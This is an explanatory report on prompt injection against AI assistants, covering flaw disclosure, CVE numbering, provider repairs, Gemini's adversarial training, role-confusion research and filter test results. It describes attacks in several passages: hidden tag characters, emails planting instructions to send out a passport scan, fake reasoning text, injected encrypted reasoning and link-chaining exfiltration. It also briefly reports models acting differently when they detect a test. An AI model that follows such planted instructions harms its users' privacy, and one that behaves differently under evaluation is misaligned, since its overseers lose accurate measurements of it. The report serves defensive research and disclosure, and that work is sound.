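A third group thinks each company should fix what it controls. The provider would filter hidden text and train its model to resist planted instructions, and the builder of the email assistant would limit what the model can do when that training fails. This group also wants a coordinator for flaws that affect several companies, because a researcher who finds one often tells only one company, which has little reason to warn its competitors.

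### Dividing the duties

Microsoft's "AI shared responsibility model" divides responsibility between Microsoft and the customers of its Azure cloud. It separates an AI system into three layers: the platform, which includes the model and the computers it runs on; the application; and usage, meaning what people and their employers do with the finished product. Microsoft's share depends on what the customer buys. Microsoft does most of the work for a company that uses Copilot, and less for one that builds on a hosted model. A company that runs its own model on rented computers does most of the work itself.

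An independent maker of an email assistant is in that middle position. Applied to the assistant, the division looks roughly like this:

| Layer | Who is responsible | Main duties | Part played in a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Model provider | Training and running the model, filtering at the API | The model follows the planted instruction |
| Application | Builder | Instructions, tools, permissions, the builder's own filters | The software gives the model a stranger's email and carries out its tool call |
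| Usage | The woman or her employer | Choosing which accounts to connect, checking what she approves | She connected her mailbox and clicked "Summarise" |

Many faults belong clearly to one layer. The builder has to fix an assistant that sends a message without the promised confirmation step, and the provider has to fix an API that delivers one customer's text to another. But a prompt injection involves all three layers. Microsoft expects safety systems in both the platform and the application, which makes sense because a second filter may catch what the first missed. When an attack gets past both, the provider and the builder can each say that the other's filter should have stopped it.

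A list of duties also needs to specify who tells whom about a flaw. If a company that issues CVE numbers learns of a flaw in a component from another supplier that also issues them, the CVE Program requires the company to notify the supplier and give it the first chance to number the flaw. OpenAI can issue numbers, and so can Anthropic since 28 July 2026, according to Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). But the rule binds only companies in the programme, which few small builders have any reason to join. It also covers only reports from the builder to the provider.

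### Coordinated flaw disclosure

In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", an adaptation of the software industry's disclosure procedure to AI. It builds on the model card, a document in which a developer describes what a model is for and where it performs badly. The card would also define the model's intent and scope, so that researchers could report any behaviour that departs from them. The scope could grow as reports revealed uses the developer had not considered. An independent panel would decide whether disputed reports were valid.

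For example, a provider might state on the card that its model should not follow instructions in a document it is asked to summarise. A researcher who could repeatedly make the model do so would then have a valid report, even if the provider's bug bounty excluded it. However, a provider that wanted fewer valid reports could write a vaguer card. The panel is the biggest departure from current practice, in which the company that receives a report usually judges it.

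Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that they and their collaborators tried out these ideas at the hacker conference DEF CON with hundreds of red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, identifies three obstacles for the people who send reports: AI researchers have no habit of reporting flaws, few places to report them, and no legal protection. The paper recommends that researchers file standard reports and that developers run disclosure programmes able to coordinate reports of flaws that transfer between models. Longpre and Appel explain that it also supplies a report template, designs for flaw bounties, and legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research.

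Someone who tests a model for prompt injection may be breaking the provider's terms of service, and could lose their account or face a lawsuit. This is a particular problem for flaws that affect several companies' models, since a researcher who tries one attack on five providers' models has to comply with five sets of terms. A promise to protect researchers from these penalties is called a safe harbour. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, supports both the safe harbour and standard reports, though it stands to gain business if more developers set up bounty programmes.

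### What FLARE-AI found

The same group then built a reporting system, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They began by comparing 12 existing systems. Four belong to AI developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. The other eight belong to security coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, public databases of AI incidents, and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine who worked for AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

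The team identified five problems:

- Researchers often do not know where to report. Many had never heard of OpenAI's or Anthropic's channels, and AI researchers were even less familiar with CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE, a non-profit that helps to run the CVE Program.
- The systems accept different things. Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already happened, and they sort them into categories that do not match.
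- The forms ask for different information, from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one of MITRE's.
- Organisations that receive a report rarely pass it on in a form that others can use.
- Few systems explain what to do if the evidence is itself illegal to possess, as with sexual images of children that a model has generated.

Only 3 of the 12 systems let people report anonymously, while 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The last figure probably overstates cooperation. It includes systems run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. The count seems to reflect what each system provides for, and staff may handle a typical report differently.

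The differences between forms can make flaws harder to fix. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the reporter accessed it, because people can use Claude, for example, through Anthropic's website, the API or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. In the tests of invisible instructions, Claude appeared to be protected in Anthropic's chat product but followed hidden text in Windsurf, so a report that named only Claude could have led Anthropic's staff to test the wrong product and find nothing.

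Recipients said they also need to know whether the researcher has already published the flaw or is about to, so they can decide what to handle first. Only CERT/CC and Google ask for this.

### How one report reaches several companies

Suppose a researcher discovers a new invisible code that works on models from three providers. Without a shared system, the researcher must fill in three different forms, plus more to inform a coordinator or a database. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or longer.

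FLARE-AI's form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities instead of taking the report. For the invisible code, the researcher would answer no, yes and no, and the form would then include questions about possible attackers. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30.

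The researcher also names the affected models, and the software uses these names to list possible recipients, which can include the developers, their security teams, coordinators and incident databases. The researcher chooses which of them should get the report, or downloads it and sends it personally. The file is in a standard machine-readable format, so a company can load it directly into its flaw-tracking system. By default FLARE-AI keeps no copy, because a central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers.

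When Zhu and colleagues released the system on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its most important connection is to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI security team review reports sent through VINCE and, when a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at the institute that houses CERT/CC, says they can also issue CVE numbers and publish notes for users.

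This connection could matter more than the form itself, because a coordinator can look for other affected companies and keep asking them for answers, while the form only delivers the report. McIlvenny notes that someone who spots a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors and integrators have the same weakness. But McIlvenny advised the FLARE-AI team, so the connection is weak evidence of demand from organisations that had no part in building the system. Neither the university's article nor the paper states how many reports were delivered or flaws repaired, and Longpre and colleagues leave the system's effect on reporting and coordination to future research.

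Another gap in the system is that it can identify a model's developer from the model's name, but not which of the thousands of applications use the model. Longpre and colleagues describe flaws that spread through fine-tuning or API connections as an important area for future development. For now, the maker of an email assistant would probably hear about the new invisible code only if CERT/CC published a note or the provider passed on a warning. Providers are well placed to warn their direct customers, who have accounts with them, but not builders who buy the model through a cloud company.

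### Whether a model's behaviour can have a CVE number

It is hard to assign a CVE number, the obvious label for a flaw that affects more than one company, to a flaw in a hosted model, because a CVE record has to identify an affected product and should specify the vulnerable versions. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), a working group on AI pointed out that companies often update AI services daily or more often. The group was also unsure whether poor answers count as a vulnerability, or what to do about a model trained on medical questions that a customer then uses for business.

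When the group's members were asked which cases deserved a CVE number, their answers gave "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when to assign numbers to AI flaws, including prompt injection. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications and not in the models themselves. The programme does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook by early December 2026.

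For example, a flaw in GitLab's code-management software received the number CVE-2024-3303 in February 2025. It let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions of GitLab. Customers could therefore check whether they had one and install a newer release, whereas an entry for the underlying model would have given them nothing to install.

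NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers should normally be assigned to frameworks and applications rather than to models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also releases models, proposes two tests for assigning a number to a model. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and the problem must be specific enough to that model for a number to help users find and repair it. In NVIDIA's view, jailbreaks and leaks of training data almost always fail both tests, since every model is susceptible to them. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for a model whose training data was deliberately poisoned to plant a hidden behaviour.

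The second test is sensible, but some model-level flaws pass it. OpenAI removed tag characters before its models could act on them, while Gemini kept following instructions written in them. With a number attached to the affected Gemini models, builders would have known which models needed an input filter.

NVIDIA also compares model attacks with SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes on a dangerous query, not in the database. This comparison assumes that an application can use the model safely. David C of the NCSC rejects it for prompt injection. If an application can't use the model safely, the CVE rule on products that rely on another product would assign the flaw to the model, under a single CVE number. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* disagrees with NVIDIA and calls for new standards for AI vulnerabilities to be built into the CVE Program.

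For now, providers make the first decision about whether a flaw in their own models gets a CVE number. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its CVE policy. It also generally gives no numbers to flaws on its own servers, so even a tokenizer flaw that OpenAI accepted as a security problem could go without one. Withholding a number is understandable if OpenAI has repaired the flaw and customers have nothing to do, but much harder to defend if builders still have to protect themselves. The CVE Program recommends a number for any vulnerability that requires "action or risk assessment" by others, which includes a flaw that a provider tells builders to plan for.

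Two other CVE rules favour assigning a number in doubtful cases. A company that can't decide whether something is a vulnerability should still give it a number. A behaviour that was once harmless may also become a vulnerability when circumstances change, as when faster computers make an old encryption method unsafe. Gemini's growing ability to read tag characters would fit this second rule.

The programme's AI work in 2026 has mostly dealt with the large number of bugs that AI finds in ordinary software, rather than with flaws in AI models. After its July forum on the subject, for which more than 700 people registered, the CVE Program (2026) reported no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets rules for AI companies that assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover, including a requirement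 for human validation, but it has no separate rules for flaws in how their own models behave. A flaw without a CVE number can still get an entry in a specialised database such as AVID, which FLARE-AI also supports, but security teams are less likely to check there.

### The danger that everyone waits

Critics of shared responsibility worry that each party will leave the work to the others. The provider may expect builders to contain the damage while builders expect the provider to improve its filter, and both may assume that someone else has reported the flaw to the coordinator.

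Game theorists study a simple version of this problem, the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several companies receive the same report, and only one of them needs to investigate it and alert the others. Doing so costs $200 in staff time, but if nobody does it, each company loses $1,000. Every company would rather spend $200 than lose $1,000, but would prefer that another company do the work.

If the companies decide independently and all behave alike, they reach an equilibrium when acting and waiting leave each company equally well off on average. This happens when there is a 20 per cent chance that none of the others will act. With two companies, each waits 20 per cent of the time, so neither acts in 4 per cent of cases. With ten companies, each waits about 84 per cent of the time, and none acts in about 17 per cent of cases. Sending a report to more companies can therefore make it more likely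 that nobody deals with it.

The example suggests that a system like FLARE-AI needs to put one recipient in charge of each report as well as deliver copies, although real companies are not identical and some have staff whose job is to handle reports. CERT/CC can take charge when a report reaches it through VINCE, but the person reporting may leave CERT/CC off the list of recipients. Alternatively, a rule could make the first company to receive a report responsible for it until another company accepts it in writing.

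A coordinator cannot make anyone repair a model. CERT/CC can set a disclosure date and publish the flaw, and participation in FLARE-AI is voluntary. In the MCP dispute, a coordinator would have saved OX Security some work but might not have changed Anthropic's mind about the shared code.

The better answer to the critics is to give the provider and the builder separate duties that neither can meet by blaming the other. The economic model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari supports this, since it gave its best results when both had duties. For prompt injection, the provider could be required to remove hidden text that software can recognise and to publish how often known attacks still succeed. The builder of the email assistant could be required to make it ask the woman before sending anything to a new address. Each company could do its part without waiting for the other, and an outsider could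 check whether it had.

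## Whether a provider can repair model behaviour

A duty to repair a model has little effect if nobody knows how to repair it. Providers have completely blocked some kinds of input. They have only reduced how often attacks succeed when the planted instructions are in ordinary words, though the reduction is large in the newest models.

### What "fixed" can mean

Suppose a researcher reports an email that makes the woman's assistant forward her messages to a stranger. The provider could block that email and close copies of it. The researcher's demonstration would stop working, but someone who reworded the email could probably still make the assistant forward her messages.

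A provider can block a whole class of inputs, including examples that nobody has sent yet, as OpenAI did with tag characters. Such a repair covers only inputs that fit the definition of the class, and GPT-5.2 still followed instructions written in zero-width characters.

A provider can also make planted instructions succeed less often without stopping them entirely. Builders need to know which kind of repair they are getting. If the provider has closed a whole class of attack, they can stop worrying about it, but if only the success rate has fallen, they still have to limit what the assistant can do.

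Some flaws go months without a complete fix. Håkon Måløy reported one to Microsoft in which hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the next document it helped write (Willison, 2026). Microsoft had 144 days to work on it, but at publication no mitigation covered the full class of attack.

Providers have four main ways to change how a hosted model behaves. None of them alters a copy of an open-weight model that someone has already downloaded.

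| Repair | How soon it can ship | Whom it reaches | What it may break | How an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning input at the API | Quickly, without retraining | Everyone using that API, even on pinned versions | Text that needs the deleted characters | A few tests, since the result is the same each time |
| Adding a classifier | Quickly, without retraining the main model | Products and customers for whom the provider switches it on | Harmless requests that resemble attacks | Many attempts, in new wordings |
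| Further training | With the next model | Builders who move to that model | Potentially any other behaviour | Many attempts, adapted to the new model |
| Redesigning the interface | Quickly if a feature is removed, slowly if the model needs a new design | Users of the changed interface | Applications that rely on the old one | Trying the old feature, or inspecting the model's internals |

### Cleaning and classifiers

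Cleaning, which OpenAI used for tag characters, is the simplest repair. The provider can publish the list of characters it deletes, and anyone can test it. Cleaning cannot remove an instruction in plain English, because the same words might appear in an ordinary email.

A classifier is a second model that estimates whether a text contains an attack. It may check the main model's input or output, and some classifiers read the main model's internal activity. OpenAI added this last type for GPT-5.6 to detect attempted cyberattacks, alongside the refusals it had trained into the model.

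Anthropic has measured how well safeguards protect a model that is itself unchanged. It tested four models in a web browser against an automated attacker that adapted its attacks and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The existing safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6 per cent, but an improved set lowered it to 1.4 per cent. For Sonnet 4, an older model, the three figures were 13.8, 10.7 and 2.0 per cent. Attacks on the older model with the improved safeguards succeeded less often than attacks on Opus 4.5 without them.

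Anthropic developed these safeguards after previewing its own browser extension, and a builder who uses the same model through the API may not get them. Customers of one company can also get different safeguards on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

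The main drawback of classifiers is false alarms. If a classifier scans ten million harmless emails a day and wrongly flags 1 per cent, it will interfere with 100,000 of them. A provider can make the classifier less sensitive, but then more attacks get through. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses.

Safeguards can greatly reduce a model's performance. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent when its safeguards interfered. On a test of longer tasks, the safeguards diverted some of the work to an older model, Opus 4.8, which completed 17.6 per cent of it. Fable 5 completed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself. These safeguards target dangerous requests from users, so a classifier for planted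 instructions might cause fewer problems or different ones.

Classifiers also make independent testing harder. Testers who evaluate the model without them are measuring a product that the public cannot use, and results obtained with them may be out of date as soon as the provider adjusts a threshold.

### How Google trained Gemini against planted instructions

Customers get the results of further training only when the provider releases a new model, but new models now come out often. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September.

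The best-documented example of such training is Google DeepMind's work on Gemini 2.5, which Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In a typical test, a simulated user mentioned a passport number early in a long conversation and later asked for a summary of the latest email. The email contained an instruction to send the number to the attacker. An attack succeeded only if Gemini made the right tool call with the right number.

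Three programs wrote the planted instructions. Each tried a wording, measured how well it worked and revised it. They could do this with a defence switched on, so they could adapt to it as a determined attacker would. Their final wording also had to work in conversations they had not practised on. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one program succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in every scenario, and producing a highly effective instruction cost less than $10.

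To train the next model, the team generated varied conversations involving many tools. It then used the attack programs to produce thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a correct response. To get these responses, the team added an explicit warning about private data and kept the answers in which the model ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. Finally, it trained Gemini on these examples and added some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of examples. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so that the team could test whether the model also resisted attacks when using a tool left out of the training.

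| Attack program | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six success rates fell from 89 to 42 per cent. The training worked best against Beam Search, which adds strings of random tokens to an instruction. TAP and Actor-Critic generate ordinary sentences, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool.

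These attacks adapted to the new model. When the team instead reused 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had relied on that test alone. A provider that checks a repair only by rerunning the reported attacks can make the same mistake.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable in other ways. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made the attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's better. They had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and had not seen robustness improve as the models became more capable.

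The training did not noticeably harm Gemini's performance on other tasks. The team's main public evidence is a score on a popular chatbot leaderboard that matched those of other leading models. This suggests that ordinary conversations did not suffer, but the score could easily fail to reflect a small increase in wrongly refused tool calls.

The team also tried eight defences that leave the model unchanged, including classifiers and ways of marking untrusted text. Adaptive attacks did at least as well as ready-made ones in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. One filter, which rejected improbable word sequences, missed the best attack more than 90 per cent of the time even when the team allowed it to reject 1 per cent of harmless text.

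The most effective addition was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal the user's private information. With the calendar tool, TAP succeeded against Gemini 2.0 only 10.8 per cent of the time when the warning was included. For the retrained Gemini 2.5, the warning cut the rate from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent. In this scenario the warning achieved much more than the training, and the two together worked best. However, the woman might want her assistant to send her passport number to an airline, which the warning forbids. Shi and colleagues also think the warning may work less well against attacks with several steps, which they did not test.

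They conclude that training is necessary but cannot make a model immune. Their results may be somewhat too favourable, since they used the same attack programs for training and testing, but the tests also left out the extra protections in Google's products.

### Why models misjudge who is speaking

Some attacks still work after training, partly because models have trouble telling who wrote the text they are reading. The provider marks text as coming from the builder, the user, a tool or the model itself. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely much more on how the text sounds than on these markers.

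To measure this, they put each passage of ordinary web text inside five different sets of markers, one set at a time. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers from the model's internal numbers. Since the passages were the same for every set, the probe could learn only how the markers affected the model.

The researchers next applied the probe to a conversation about gardening, in which the model had written out its reasoning before answering. With the correct markers, the probe gave an average probability of 85 per cent that this part was the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent without markers and 85 per cent when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The style of the text had almost the same effect inside the model as the official label, and a stronger effect when the two conflicted.

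Prompt injection involves a similar disagreement, because the injected text sounds like a user but arrives in a tool's output. The researchers marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probe still gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the user had written them.

This confusion predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the command stayed the same while the surrounding text varied. The attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like a user's words, and 70 per cent in the group where it rated the command most like them.

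A second experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. The team planted text that imitated a model's private reasoning and justified a harmful request. This worked about 60 per cent of the time across six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, while ordinary jailbreaks almost never worked. Absurd justifications worked nearly as well as plausible ones. But when another model rewrote the text in a different style without changing the argument, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

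Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might resist an attack. It could correctly perceive that an instruction comes from a web page and ignore it, however it is worded, or it could recognise a familiar kind of attack, such as a request for a file of passwords. They think current defences depend mostly on recognising familiar attacks, so providers will have to keep adding patterns as attackers find new wordings.

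They also argue that recognition has a drawback. Suppose the woman asks her assistant to send a scan of her passport to the travel agent. A thief might plant an instruction to send the same scan to a different address. If the model cannot tell who made each request, making it more cautious about the thief's also makes it more likely to refuse the woman's. Similarly, a model that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning may start to distrust its real reasoning.

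This explains why repairs tend to be piecemeal, but it does not prove they always will be. The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may separate speakers better. Willison reads the research as confirming that models can't reliably distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted input. Ye and colleagues leave open whether better design and training could make this distinction reliable. Their probe could show whether a repair changes how a model represents speakers or only teaches it to recognise more attacks. But only the provider of a hosted model has the internal numbers needed to run the probe.

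### Redesigning the interface

A provider can also change what its API allows. Some Claude models let a builder write the first words of the model's answer, which helps enforce a format but also helps anyone trying to jailbreak the model. Anthropic removed the feature from its 4.6 models. Willison notes that it still works in Haiku 4.5, so applications built on that model still carry the risk.

Another case affected Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which return a model's hidden reasoning to applications in encrypted form so that the application can send it back with the next request. In August 2026, Willison described research in which the researchers passed this encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider and got that model to reveal it. An attacker could also put instructions in the encrypted blocks, and models followed these unusually readily. All three providers acknowledged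 the report, and the researchers could not reproduce the attacks afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a provider in such a case has fixed the whole class of flaw or only blocked the method the researchers used.

In a third redesign, Anthropic changed the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. To stop planted instructions from sending out private data in a web address, Anthropic had allowed the tool to open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul found that a malicious site could exploit the last permission by leading Claude through a series of links that spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that permission, so this attack no longer works, however the attacker words the instruction. As a result, Claude can no longer use the tool to follow links from one page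 to another.

Providers could make these changes because each attack depended on a particular feature, but there is no such feature to remove that would stop a model from confusing instructions with data. A provider would have to build a better separation between the two into the model, for example by adding a signal to each token's internal representation to show where the token came from. Researchers have proposed several such designs, all of which would require builders to label their text accurately. Marking untrusted text inside the prompt is easier, but spotlighting, the version that Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini, was only marginally successful.

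### What the newest tests measured

Results from 2026 are much better than Google's from 2025, but many of them are for the model and its safeguards together. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser tests of May 2026, 31.5 per cent of attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 alone, compared with 0.5 per cent when safeguards were on. Both figures are for the model with extended reasoning. With extended reasoning off, no attack got past the safeguards in any of 129 environments.

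The rate for the model alone was much higher than the 8.0 per cent Anthropic had measured for Opus 4.5 in a browser. This does not mean that the newer model was worse, because the tests were different and the later one was probably harder. In the May tests, the rate for models without safeguards had fallen from 50.7 per cent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 5 did better still, with no attack succeeding in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, so builders can't assume the same result from the model alone. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time with Opus 5 and 5.5 per cent with Opus 4.8.

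Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released two months later, describes tests run without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products. It reports that the model performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The model also refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Resistance to prompt injection and refusal of malicious requests evidently do not always improve together.

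OpenAI's results depend on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers tests with GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the builder's instructions. In OpenAI's tests of instructions planted in emails, web pages and other material, attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI says that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, partly because of new training techniques.

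Most of these figures come from the providers. Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its models with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 running with Claude Code's auto mode, a safeguard that checks each action. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an attacker might use, about 4 per cent of all such scenarios could still be vulnerable. Later that month, Willison reported that Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in the same mode which, by Rehberger's account, worked 80 per cent of the time. The attack used misleading files instead of a planted instruction, so it doesn't contradict the test, but it shows that a set of scenarios can miss effective attacks.

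Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which could make them look either safer or less safe than they are. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs of awareness of being tested influencing a choice in 43 per cent of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. The audits did not test for prompt injection.

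### Six thousand failed attempts

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to email an AI assistant called Fiu and make it reveal secrets from a file it could access. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), Irarrázaval reports that Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders within three days. By June, when Willison wrote about the challenge, around 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, all without success.

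This is useful evidence because the attackers were outsiders with their own ideas. It suggests that casual attacks on a good model now rarely work, even without elaborate defences. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

But the pool was mostly single emails from people who got little or no response. A patient attacker could learn from each reply and adjust the next message. After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted that the messages were probably a coordinated security exercise. An assistant in normal use would not have that reason to be suspicious if one malicious email arrived among a hundred genuine ones.

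Fiu also had an unusually simple rule, since no legitimate email would require it to reveal the secrets. The woman's assistant has to send private information to some people and withhold it from others.

Other tests of the same model had very different results. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The email challenge is therefore a poor guide for builders judging an agent that operates a computer.

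### Low rates and repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent.

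The formula overestimates the danger here because some targets are harder than others. Suppose that each attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success against 63 per cent of the targets and no chance against the rest. The overall success rate would then be 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 34 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures could fit too, but the example shows why an average is a poor guide to the risk for any one application. One builder's assistant may be safe from that set of attacks, while a persistent attacker will probably succeed against a less resistant assistant built on the same model.

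Many attackers do not care whose assistant they hijack. If the 2.0 per cent measured for Opus 5 applied to real mailboxes, an attacker who sent 15 emails to each of 10,000 users could expect to hijack about 200 of their assistants. Real attackers may be less skilled than Gray Swan's, or may find an approach that works much more often.

Lowering an attack's success rate still helps, because the attacker then needs more attempts, and each failure gives someone a chance to notice the attack. For planted instructions, though, the provider cannot close the attacker's account, because the requests arrive through the account of the application that reads the emails. During Irarrázaval's challenge, Google's fraud detection reacted to the volume of messages by suspending the account Fiu used.

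## Whether safeguards in the application are enough

No provider has made a model immune to planted instructions, so the builder of an email assistant has to rely partly on safeguards in the application. Some of these can reliably stop an attacker from stealing files, but none can ensure that a summary is true.

Suppose the woman's assistant can read email from anyone, search her private files and send messages. It then has what Willison (2026) calls the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. She clicks "Summarise" on an email from an attacker posing as her travel agent. The email contains an instruction for the assistant to find the scan of her passport and send it to the attacker's address.

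### Stricter instructions

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model never to act on requests it finds in emails or files. This sometimes works well, as it did for Fiu, the assistant that nobody managed to trick by email.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much more persistent attacker, a program that used a language model to study each reply and revise its approach over hundreds of rounds. The program made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running with their default safety settings, all revealed every secret in the test, the first two within ten rounds.

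Someone who emails the woman usually can't see how her assistant responds, so an attack is harder for a real attacker than for this program. Strict instructions are still worth including because they take almost no effort to add, but the builder can't count on the model to follow them every time.

One defence did hold through 15,000 attacks without leaking a secret. It used ordinary code to check each answer before the user received it. No wording can make this code ignore its rule, but the builder has to specify what it looks for. A builder can list the company's own access keys, but nobody can list every private fact in the woman's mailbox.

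### Input filters

A builder's input filter can delete tag characters, as Amp's apparently does. To catch instructions written in ordinary words, the builder needs a classifier, which will miss some attacks and block some harmless emails.

*LongPIBench* (2026) compares nine such detectors on several tasks, including email summaries. On the emails, four detectors missed at least 85 per cent of the attacks, including two that missed them all. The other five wrongly flagged at least 43 per cent of the harmless messages, including two that flagged every message. The detector with the best balance missed 21 per cent of attacks and flagged 43 per cent of harmless emails. The test used artificial emails and one style of attack, so the rates could be quite different in a real mailbox.

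*CT0* (2026) reports better results from a test in which an agent had 32 harmless tasks to complete and faced 64 attack attempts. One filter cut successful attacks from 16 to 4, but it also cut the harmless tasks completed from 23 to 13. With a second filter, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A builder would be happy with the second filter, but the test used only two fixed attacks, and nobody rewrote them to get past it.

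Attacks that filters miss can still be effective. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines two detectors in production use. The attacks they missed worked on the target models 39 to 44 per cent of the time, about the same as the attacks they caught. The detectors had let through between 53 and 68 per cent of all the attacks that worked.

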